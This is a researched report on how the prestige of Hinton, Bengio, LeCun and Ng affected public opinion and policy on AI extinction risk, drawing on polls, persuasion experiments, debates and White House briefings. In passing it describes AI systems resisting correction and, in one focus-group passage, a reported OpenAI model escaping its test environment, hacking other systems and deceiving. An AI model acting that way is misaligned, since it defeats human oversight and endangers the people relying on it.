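# Prominent machine learning scientists and the authority of AI risk claims

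## The scientists, the 2023 statement and the idea of transferred authority

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems adjust themselves to examples instead of following rules written out by programmers. Its most successful form, deep learning, uses neural networks, which are large webs of simple computing units with adjustable connections. Chatbots, image generators and most other well-known AI products of the 2020s run on such networks. In the spring of 2023, two founders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, publicly warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who were similarly famous in the field, rejected the warning. Most people who followed the dispute could not check the technical arguments, so they had to decide how much weight to give the reputations of the scientists on each side.

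The dispute continues. In September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction from AI are "much more science ..." (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Two weeks later, Forlini reported that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). That November, Bengio told CBS News that he feared society was not ready for what was coming (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

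### The four scientists

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, began working on neural networks in the 1970s, when most of the field was trying to build intelligence from logic and hand-written rules. Many researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, according to the National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the work that made backpropagation widely known. The procedure works backwards from a network's error to compute how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts every connection to make the error smaller. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that broke the records in image recognition, and Google bought the company they had formed around it. Hinton worked at Google until the spring of 2023 and remains an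 emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. With Bengio and LeCun he won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Callaway's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) attributes to foundational work that made modern machine learning possible. The Nobel came more than a year after his first warnings, so it could have increased only the attention he received later.

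Yoshua Bengio has spent most of his career at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. In 2003 he and his colleagues published a neural network that learned to represent each word as a list of numbers while learning to predict the next word of a text. In 2014 his group introduced attention, a way for a network to pick out the parts of its input that matter for the next step. Today's chatbots depend on both ideas. According to his website, he is the most cited living scientist in any field. In early 2023 he was a professor and the head of Mila. By late 2026 he was also co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI systems meant to be safe by design, and, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio*, co-chair of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Any assessment of his authority on AI risk therefore has to specify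 a date, because he has now worked on the subject for some years but had not when he first spoke up.

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, developed convolutional neural networks, in part at Bell Labs in the late 1980s. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so a network that learns to recognise a stroke in one corner can recognise it anywhere. AlexNet was a convolutional network. LeCun joined New York University in 2003 and Meta, then Facebook, in 2013. The World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun* lists him as founding director of the company's AI research laboratory and later its chief AI scientist, which was his post in 2023. He announced his departure in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that within a month he was in talks with investors that would value his new company, AMI Labs, at about $3.5 billion before its launch. AMI Labs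 is trying to build "world models", systems that understand physics and plan actions, whereas a chatbot predicts the next word. LeCun is its executive chairman and still holds a chair at New York University.

Andrew Ng has no Turing Award. He was the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, and then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, where, according to his website, he led an AI group of about 1,300 people. His widest influence has come through teaching. In 2011 he made his Stanford machine learning course public online. More than 100,000 people enrolled, and the education company Coursera grew out of it. In 2023 he chaired Coursera, ran the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and an investment fund, and taught at Stanford as an adjunct professor. In 2026 he also became chief executive of LearnVector, a tutoring company in which Coursera has invested $100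 million.

Ng's prestige comes mainly from leading teams and training engineers, while that of the other three comes from discoveries, and it is not obvious how a layperson should weigh one kind of record against the other. Deferring to the Turing Award winners does not resolve the disagreement, because the three of them split two to one.

### The AI risk claim before 2023

In this report, the AI risk claim is the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its defenders usually argue that companies may build systems that surpass people at planning, research and persuasion, and that no one yet knows how to make sure such a system pursues the goals its makers intend. They argue that a system with other goals would have reason to resist correction and, if capable enough, might succeed. Some add that people could deliberately use such systems to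 do catastrophic harm. A person can accept the claim and still think catastrophe unlikely. The claim does not cover biased software, fraud or lost jobs.

The idea is as old as the field. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine that designs better machines could leave human intelligence far behind. But the people who devoted their careers to the argument in the 2000s and 2010s came from outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk brought the worry to a wide audience.

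Critics emphasized this. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, answered Bostrom by polling fellows of the field's main American society, most of whom thought that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. The complaint about standing had some merit, because someone who has never trained a network has little feel for how such systems fail or which imagined abilities are close, and can easily reason with great care about a machine that nobody will build. The complaint did not apply to everyone. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had been making the case for years, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had voiced the worry before the company existed. Still, neither had the standing of a founder of deep learning, the technique that was producing the new systems.

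After Hinton and Bengio warned about AI risk, critics could no longer say that the people who understood neural networks were not worried. But answering an objection about who is making a claim does not by itself give people a reason to believe it.

### March to May 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model then on the market, on 14 March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hinton. Hinton did not sign. LeCun and Ng argued against the pause together in an online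 discussion on 7 April.

On 5 April Bengio explained his signature in an essay on his website and asked for slower development. On 1 May news broke that Hinton had left Google. According to the CBS News headline *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*, he left to talk about the technology's potential dangers, and Hinton himself said he wanted to do so without having to consider the effect on his employer. On 22 May Bengio published a longer essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, which set out step by step how a system could come to act against human interests. In his later announcement of LawZero, he said he had changed the direction of his research in 2023 after recognising how fast private laboratories were advancing.

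The 2023 statement followed on 30 May. Within about ten weeks, two of the three Turing laureates had moved from the research literature into a public campaign by separate routes.

### The statement of 30 May

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy, published the 2023 statement. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability, date or mechanism, and asked for no law, pause or treaty.

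David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a letter, to draw a broader consensus. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, defended the choice in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), arguing that length can get in the way of the core message. The plan seems to have worked with two critics of the March letter. Bill Gates had declined to sign that letter because he doubted that a pause by one group would solve anything, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had complained that it lacked technical detail. Both signed the 2023 statement, which had even less detail but required no action from them. Because the sentence was written to attract people with differing views, a signature is little evidence of what the signer believes beyond it.

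The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* wrote alongside its text that they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge matters for a view that might embarrass its holder. A researcher who is privately worried, but believes that almost no colleague agrees, may keep quiet to protect their reputation, and this silence strengthens the same belief in other researchers. A public list of names can make it easier for them to speak up, especially if the first names belong to people whom no one can dismiss as cranks. Hendrycks thought that roughly this was happening in the field. Popular Science's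 *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* cites his description of the 2023 statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders, and his view that many more people shared the worry in private than even AI researchers supposed.

On this reading, the list was evidence about opinion, and it could have served its purpose among researchers without convincing outsiders that extinction was a real prospect. In a post for an online forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers also hoped to bring the risk further into the "Overton window", the range of positions that people can hold in public and still be taken seriously. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and presented the coalition as "establishing" that extinction from AI was among the world's most important problems. Most of the rest of the release listed the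 signatories' distinctions: Turing Awards, citation ranks, standard textbooks and roles in creating famous systems.

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of publication. Over 100 of the signatories were professors of AI. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact and listed Hinton and Bengio first. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and critics immediately questioned their motives. LeCun and Ng did not sign, and the press release pointed out that no leader from Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, had signed.

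The list also included people from well outside AI. The Center labels somewhat more than half of the first 50 names on its page "AI Scientists" and the rest "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes a member of the US Congress, a constitutional lawyer, a former UN disarmament official and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. McKibben told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that it might deal with one such problem in time. The press release described Martin Hellman as one of three Turing Award winners behind the 2023 statement, but he won the prize for cryptography, and the Center's own page does not class him as an AI scientist. His award could impress readers of the release even though it had nothing to do with neural networks.

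### Prestige, expertise and transferred authority

A baker can illustrate the terms that help describe what happens when a reader is impressed in this way. Suppose she has won national prizes for her bread. The prizes and the queue at her door are signs of her *prestige*, her standing among colleagues and the public. Her *expertise* is the knowledge and skill that make her judgments about flour, dough and ovens more reliable than a layperson's. *Authority* is the weight other people give to her word. If her customers store their loaves as she advises, she has authority on storing bread. A customer who takes the advice because it comes from her, without judging the reasons, shows *deference*.

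Suppose a customer with diabetes asks the baker whether he can safely eat white bread every day, and he changes his diet because of her answer. He has trusted her on a medical question because of what she achieved in baking, which is a *transfer of authority*. His trust is not necessarily foolish. The baker knows exactly what goes into the loaf, perhaps better than his doctor does, but she does not know how it affects his blood sugar. How far he should trust her depends on how much of his question her knowledge covers, and he cannot judge that from her prizes.

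Hinton and Bengio earned their prestige by finding out how to make networks learn. Some parts of the AI risk claim concern that subject, such as how quickly the systems will gain abilities and whether training can fix their goals. Other parts depend on how companies and governments behave in a race, and on how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. People who think machine learning covers most of the claim will see the public's response to the warnings as ordinary deference to experts, while those who think it covers little will see a transfer of authority, and perhaps a bad one.

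Polls, experiments and the record of what politicians did can show whether the endorsements influenced people, provided that one compares what happened with what would have happened anyway. That comparison is hard for 2023 because GPT-4 had come out only weeks before, and the Center for AI Safety itself cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Whether the endorsements should have influenced people is a separate question. It depends on how much more likely Hinton and Bengio were to say what they said if the AI risk claim is true than if it is false. The two answers can differ, since a famous scientist may persuade millions of people who would have believed the opposite just as readily from the same person, and people may ignore a warning that deserved attention.

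## What the endorsements did to public opinion

### Two polls, six weeks apart

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that runs opinion surveys, polled American adults about AI in mid-April 2023 and again on 2 and 3 June. The April poll took place a month after GPT-4's release, when the open letter calling for a pause had been in the news for weeks, but before Hinton left Google and before the 2023 statement came out. The June poll began three days after the statement. If that spring's warnings quickly alarmed the public, people should have been more worried in June than in April.

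Americans were barely more worried about AI in June than in April. In April, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and in June it asked a new sample of 2,407 people the same question. After adjusting both samples to match the adult population, it estimated that 71 percent worried at most a little in April and 68 percent in June. A randomly chosen American in June had an estimated 52 percent chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50 percent would mean no change. The margin of error includes both no change and a small fall in worry.

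Daily worry is a demanding measure, though, because a person can think that AI may well end humanity without worrying about it every day. The probability that people give to extinction would have been a better test, but Rethink Priorities changed the format of that question between the two polls. In April people chose from verbal labels, and "not at all likely" was the most common answer. In June they gave a percentage, and the median answer was a 15 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The new format could account for all of the apparent increase in alarm. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested several formats on the American public and found substantially lower probabilities among people who clicked on a range than among people who typed a number or moved a slider.

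### Agreement with the 2023 statement

In June Rethink Priorities also asked people whether they agreed with the 2023 statement. An estimated 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. These figures do not show how many people the signatories persuaded. Nobody had polled the statement before Hinton, Bengio and the others signed it, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, and most Americans had said in an earlier poll that AI threatened humanity's future.

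Agreeing also committed people to very little. In April, when Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent of people picked AI and 42 percent picked nuclear war. Many of those who agreed in June that the two risks belong "alongside" each other probably still ranked AI far below nuclear war.

Rethink Priorities did not measure the effect of the signatories, which would have required showing half of the respondents the sentence alone and the other half the sentence with its famous names. The polling company YouGov came a little closer with the open letter of March 2023. It asked about a pause in three wordings, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed, and support stayed between 58 and 61 percent. Mentioning the number of signatories seems to have made little difference, although YouGov did not test whether naming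 particular ones would.

Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36 percent of those who disagreed wrote that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Another 23 percent denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought that it was not a threat yet. None of the recurring themes concerned who had signed. These respondents were judging the statement on its content, and Hinton's and Bengio's names had evidently not persuaded them. However, Rethink Priorities did not analyse the comments of people who agreed, among whom one would expect to find deference to the signatories.

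Pollsters have since asked other groups whether they agree with the same sentence. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40 percent did. These results don't support the idea that scientific prestige drives agreement, since students at a research university might be expected to be more impressed by Turing laureates than the average voter is. However, the two surveys differ in too many ways to prove that the students were less impressed.

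### Attention and lasting concern

The endorsements attracted attention. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument by Neri and Cozman that public statements by experts can make people more aware of threats such as extinction, which people know about mostly from experts and hardly at all from incidents. Search data are consistent with this argument. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) traced worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from 2021 to 2025 and found that they peaked in late May 2023, when the 2023 statement came out.

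The peak in searches rose from a very low base and did not last. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also reviewed the polls and found that concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60 percent, with no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing. They acknowledge that search counts are a crude measure of what people believe. But if the warnings of 2023 had caused a large and lasting shift in opinion, two years of polling should have shown some sign of it.

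Part of the rise in awareness also came before most of the warnings. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, asked online participants in December 2022 and again in April 2023 to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. About 7 percent named AI the first time and about 12 percent the second. ChatGPT had come out just before the first survey, and by April at least 80 percent of the participants had heard of it. Bengio had signed the open letter by then, but Hinton was still at Google. The change in public opinion between 2022 and late 2023 therefore includes the effect of ChatGPT as well as any effect of the two scientists.

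By 2026 opinion had moved further, at least on regulation. *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (600 WREC, 2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in which Republicans, previously more sceptical of government intervention, had joined a growing consensus for stronger rules. The report links the change to advancing AI capabilities. Because new models, job losses and disputes over data centers came in the three years between the 2023 statement and the poll, the two scientists' influence on the trend cannot be isolated.

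### An argument from expert opinion

Experiments can show what changes public opinion better than trends can, because the researcher decides who hears what. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. One argument appealed to expert opinion.

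Of the eleven arguments, the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of AI risk. The researchers found this striking because advocates constantly appeal to expert opinion in public. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control were the most effective.

The result may show that people defer to experts, even though it seems to show that they ignore them. As a reader of AI Impacts pointed out, the argument cited experts as putting "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. The median respondent had started at 11 percent. Someone at 11 percent who deferred to the experts would lower their estimate, and in this experiment that would look like the argument had failed. Because AI Impacts tested a number, and a low one, the result is weak evidence of what happens when a famous scientist tells people to be afraid.

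The survey was also noisy. The main round had eleven arguments, and only about 45 people read each one. Twenty percent of participants raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and the rest did not change them, for an average rise of 1.3 percentage points. Readers rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven. In an early round that printed counterarguments below each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. If a few lines of rebuttal can reverse an argument's effect, it probably matters that the public heard LeCun and Ng soon after it heard Hinton and Bengio. However, AI Impacts did not attach names to the arguments or the counterarguments.

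### Headlines, slogans and news items

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran much larger experiments. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five headlines about extinction, five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style.

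In two separate experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. The rise was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, although the evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. They did not find consistent signs that the headlines made people care less about present harms, which participants in every group rated as more likely than catastrophe. News about extinction can therefore move opinion somewhat, whoever is quoted in it. This makes it harder to say how much credit Hinton and Bengio deserve, because part of their effect on readers would have come from the message, which an unknown person could have delivered. But an unknown person would not have made the front page, and the scientists' main contribution may have been to get the headlines written. The experiments could not measure that contribution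 because they supplied the headlines themselves.

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18 covering six themes, and had them pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about extinction ranked lowest. For the two strongest themes, a message that spelled out the risk also did better than one that appealed to consensus. All four researchers take the AI risk claim seriously and work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had good reason to welcome a strong result for extinction. But the study shows only how the messages rank against each other, and even the lowest-ranked message can persuade some people.

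In April 2023, a small study by the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of seven news items to 50 Americans and questioned them before and after. One was a Fox News article about Hinton, a founder of deep learning. Its headline called him an AI "godfather" and quoted him saying that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. The article had one of the weakest effects of the seven. About 30 percent of its readers became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 48 percent for an essay in Time by Yudkowsky, who has no degree or prizes. The average estimate of the risk rose by about 4 points among readers of the Fox article and by 11 among readers of Yudkowsky's essay.

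This is still poor evidence that prestige does not work. Yudkowsky wrote an impassioned essay calling for a worldwide shutdown, whereas the "godfather" appeared in a news report with a hedged headline. Only 55 percent of the Fox article's readers trusted the channel to any degree, while more than 80 percent trusted the outlets that did best. With 50 readers per item, chance could plausibly produce an 18-point gap.

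An earlier round of the same project shows how easily one can mistake the effect of a good clip for the effect of a famous name. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that ten news items raised the average estimate of extinction risk among 500 Americans and Dutch people from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings was especially effective, and one reader, Geoffrey Miller, credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, replied that an article mostly about Hawking had not been unusually effective, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who spoke well.

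### The Munk Debate and a talk at Harvard

Two Turing laureates, Bengio and LeCun, took opposite sides in a public debate on 22 June 2023. It was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark. Afterward their share was three points lower, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners. According to the blog Global Nerdy, LeCun and Mitchell gained four points.

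Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show only the net change. If 10 percent of the audience had gone over to LeCun and 7 percent to Bengio, the result would have been the same. It was also harder for Bengio and Tegmark to gain votes, since two thirds of the audience sided with them at the start.

The debate is interesting as a test of prestige mainly because each side had an equally decorated scientist. Listeners who wanted to defer to the most decorated speaker could not have picked a side that way, and had to rely on the arguments, the other two speakers or their existing beliefs. Most of the audience seem to have kept their opinions. People who buy a ticket to a debate about human extinction have often thought about it already, so the general public might have changed their minds more.

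In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Soares has won no machine learning prizes. He talked for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35. Of the roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

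Kestin and Soares found the largest changes among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Still, a speaker without scientific prizes raised the estimates of people who were already worried. It is unknown whether Hinton would have raised them more with the same talk in the same room. Soares also had some borrowed prestige, because Harvard's science division and library hosted the talk together with a bookshop.

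### Experiments that change the messenger

No known study isolates the effect of Hinton's or Bengio's endorsement on public opinion, which is surprising because the experiment would be cheap. Researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same warning, word for word, and attribute it to Hinton in one group and to an unknown engineer in another. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a news story about Hinton's departure from Google among its texts, but its subject is the effect of wording that makes AI sound human.

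Some researchers have varied the messenger on other questions about AI. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomised both the message and its source in a survey of Americans, but their messages concerned racial bias, jobs and the social effects of language models. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a message from either a scientist or a journalist that AI was good or bad for the environment, and the fifth read no message. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news from a scientist lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points, and bad news from a journalist by 30. Good news raised it by about 20 points from either source. The messenger made a clear difference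 to only one of the many outcomes measured, the appeal of a refrigerator with AI in it.

The experiment is the best evidence that the public responds to the message and hardly to the speaker, but it applies only loosely to Hinton because the scientist in it had no name, prize or life story. The journalist was also reporting what scientists had found, so both groups received the information on scientific authority. The experiment shows that people don't mind getting science second-hand, but not how they would have reacted to the same claim with no scientist behind it.

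For comparison with endorsements by politicians, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults in June 2026 about an "AI stock transfer" proposal, and one version of the question tied it to Senator Bernie Sanders. Few Republicans admire Sanders, but 48 percent of them still supported the proposal. Who endorses a proposal apparently influences voters less on AI than on subjects where the parties have long-established positions.

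The closest thing to a messenger test for warnings of catastrophe took place in the summer of 2026, and it used executives as the messengers. The research company Engagious ran focus groups in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial up or down while listening to a script about AI. In July the script told them to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned of them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives found it unconvincing. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and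 risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and focus groups are too small to give reliable percentages. Executives are also less credible than Hinton, since they sell the product and he had given up his job. But the finding matches the search data, in which suicides linked to chatbots raised interest in regulation more than any declaration had. There was no such incident to cite in the spring of 2023, and the names of famous scientists may have influenced opinion more then than any names would today.

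### Prestige as a cue

*Nobel and Novice* (2022) reports a controlled experiment, outside AI, on how an author's prominence affects reviews of a paper. Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper for a journal. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. Among reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only Inoua's.

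The reviewers were specialists who had the whole paper to judge, and the name still changed their verdicts. Laypeople who cannot follow an argument about neural networks have more reason to rely on a name, so Hinton's probably influenced some of them. However, Smith's prize and the paper were both in economics. Huber and colleagues showed that prestige affects judgments within a field, but they did not test whether authority transfers from one question to another.

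*Knowing Who Knows* (2016), by the psychologists Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm, found that university students consider an expert's discipline when they judge a scientific claim, and give more credit to experts whose field fits the topic. This finding is less reassuring for AI risk than for a baker's medical advice, where anyone can see the mismatch. Hinton is an AI scientist, so to a layperson he seems to fit a question about AI perfectly. A layperson would have to take the AI risk claim apart, and see how much of it concerns companies, governments and forecasting, before noticing any mismatch.

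A famous name also helps only with people who recognise it. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that most of the US public cannot name any living scientist. The words "godfather of AI" and "quit Google", which newspapers supplied every time, probably influenced most Americans in 2023 more than the name Geoffrey Hinton did.

The label "AI scientist" may even be a handicap. For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues surveyed a national panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025 and found that they viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. That belief should hurt LeCun and Ng more than Hinton and Bengio, because people who hold it already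 agree with scientists who warn of such consequences. If so, some of the public's apparent trust in Hinton and Bengio would be agreement that predates their warnings.

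## What the endorsements did to policy

Hinton and Bengio may have influenced governments even if they changed few minds among the public. Most voters knew their warnings only from headlines, whereas officials could call the two scientists to testify, commission reports from them and quote them when defending a decision. A warning can put a subject on the agenda, so that ministers hold meetings about it and legislators question witnesses. It can also determine the duties, penalties and budgets that a government enacts. From 2023 to 2026 the two scientists influenced agendas much more than laws, and ChatGPT, the AI companies and a well-funded advocacy movement also helped put AI risk on the agenda.

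### Expert opinion in 2016

The US government had examined the AI risk claim once before and set it aside, partly because experts did. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the relevant passages of a White House report from October 2016. In that report, a committee of officials agreed with the "consensus of the private-sector expert community" that AI as versatile as a person was at least decades away, and concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

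Scientific societies had encouraged that conclusion. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, the main American society for AI research, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that prominent people from other disciplines had been spreading the idea in the media. Sven Koenig, writing for a similar group, complained that the press featured "celebrity non-experts". An official who had relied on this advice in 2016 had good reason to reconsider it in 2023, when two of the most celebrated experts said the opposite.

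The committee had also argued, without relying on experts, that the right policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, those policies were to deal with existing security and safety problems and to fund research on the rest. Much of what governments did in 2023 also fits that argument, which makes it harder to tell whether the scientists had changed anyone's mind.

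### Washington in 2023

On 30 March 2023, while the open letter calling for a pause was in the news, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted. She answered soberly that a process was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre laughed, as did others in the room. According to the White House (2023) transcript, she remarked on Doocy's delivery and added a few moments later that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously".

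The laughter at the White House offended people who feared extinction from AI. Three weeks later, Krueger (2023) opened *Facing ai extinction* with it and asked why more experts were not speaking up. Krueger also had the idea of a one-sentence statement, so the laughter may have helped motivate the later campaign to influence the White House.

On 31 May, the day after the 2023 statement came out, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. Unlike before, nobody laughed at the question. Kirby replied, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously" (White House, 2023).

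The Center for AI Safety, which wrote the 2023 statement, came close to crediting the signatories with the change in the White House's attitude. In a newsletter the week after the statement, it recalled Jean-Pierre's laughter, pointed to a new federal research plan that mentioned existential risk, and wrote that the White House's attitude had changed rapidly. The Center had an interest in this account because it wanted the statement to be seen as effective.

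The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is weak evidence that the endorsements changed policy. It lists "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among the problems that need more research, but it attaches no money to this risk and covers it in part of one paragraph, alongside the risk that AI becomes entangled in daily life and the tendency of systems to meet a numerical target while avoiding the intended task. NITRD (2023), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, dates the plan to 23 May, a week before the 2023 statement. Hinton's departure from Google could have influenced only the last three weeks of drafting. The drafters had worked from the 2016 and 2019 plans and from public comments requested in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The 2016 plan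 had already called for research on the safety of systems that rewrite their own software.

The change in tone between the two briefings was also smaller than it seems. Jean-Pierre had said "very seriously" in response to a prediction of certain death, read out for effect, while Kirby said "extremely seriously" in response to a calm question. As proof of the administration's concern, Kirby cited a White House meeting with technology executives held on 4 May. Neither he nor the reporter named Hinton, Bengio or any other signatory, and the reporter got the name of the Center wrong.

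Politicians in Washington were paying attention to AI well before May. When a reporter asked Joe Biden in early April whether AI was dangerous, he replied "It could be", according to The American Presidency Project. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported in the week of Jean-Pierre's laughter that lawmakers of both parties were calling for oversight. Gary Peters, the Democratic chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, was already planning a series of hearings. These politicians had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and did not need Hinton to tell them that AI had advanced. The famous names probably did make ridicule riskier, though, because a spokesman can joke more safely about a little-known writer than about the scientists who invented the technology.

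Bengio's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July shows how his prestige could affect the way lawmakers read his claims. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) mentions his Turing Award on the title page and again in the opening lines of the summary. Bengio wrote that recent advances had led many top researchers, "including us three" (himself, Hinton and LeCun), to revise their estimates of when AI would match people across a broad range of mental tasks. He was writing about timing, and LeCun had revised his estimate too, but a senator who read quickly could have concluded that all three laureates shared Bengio's fears.

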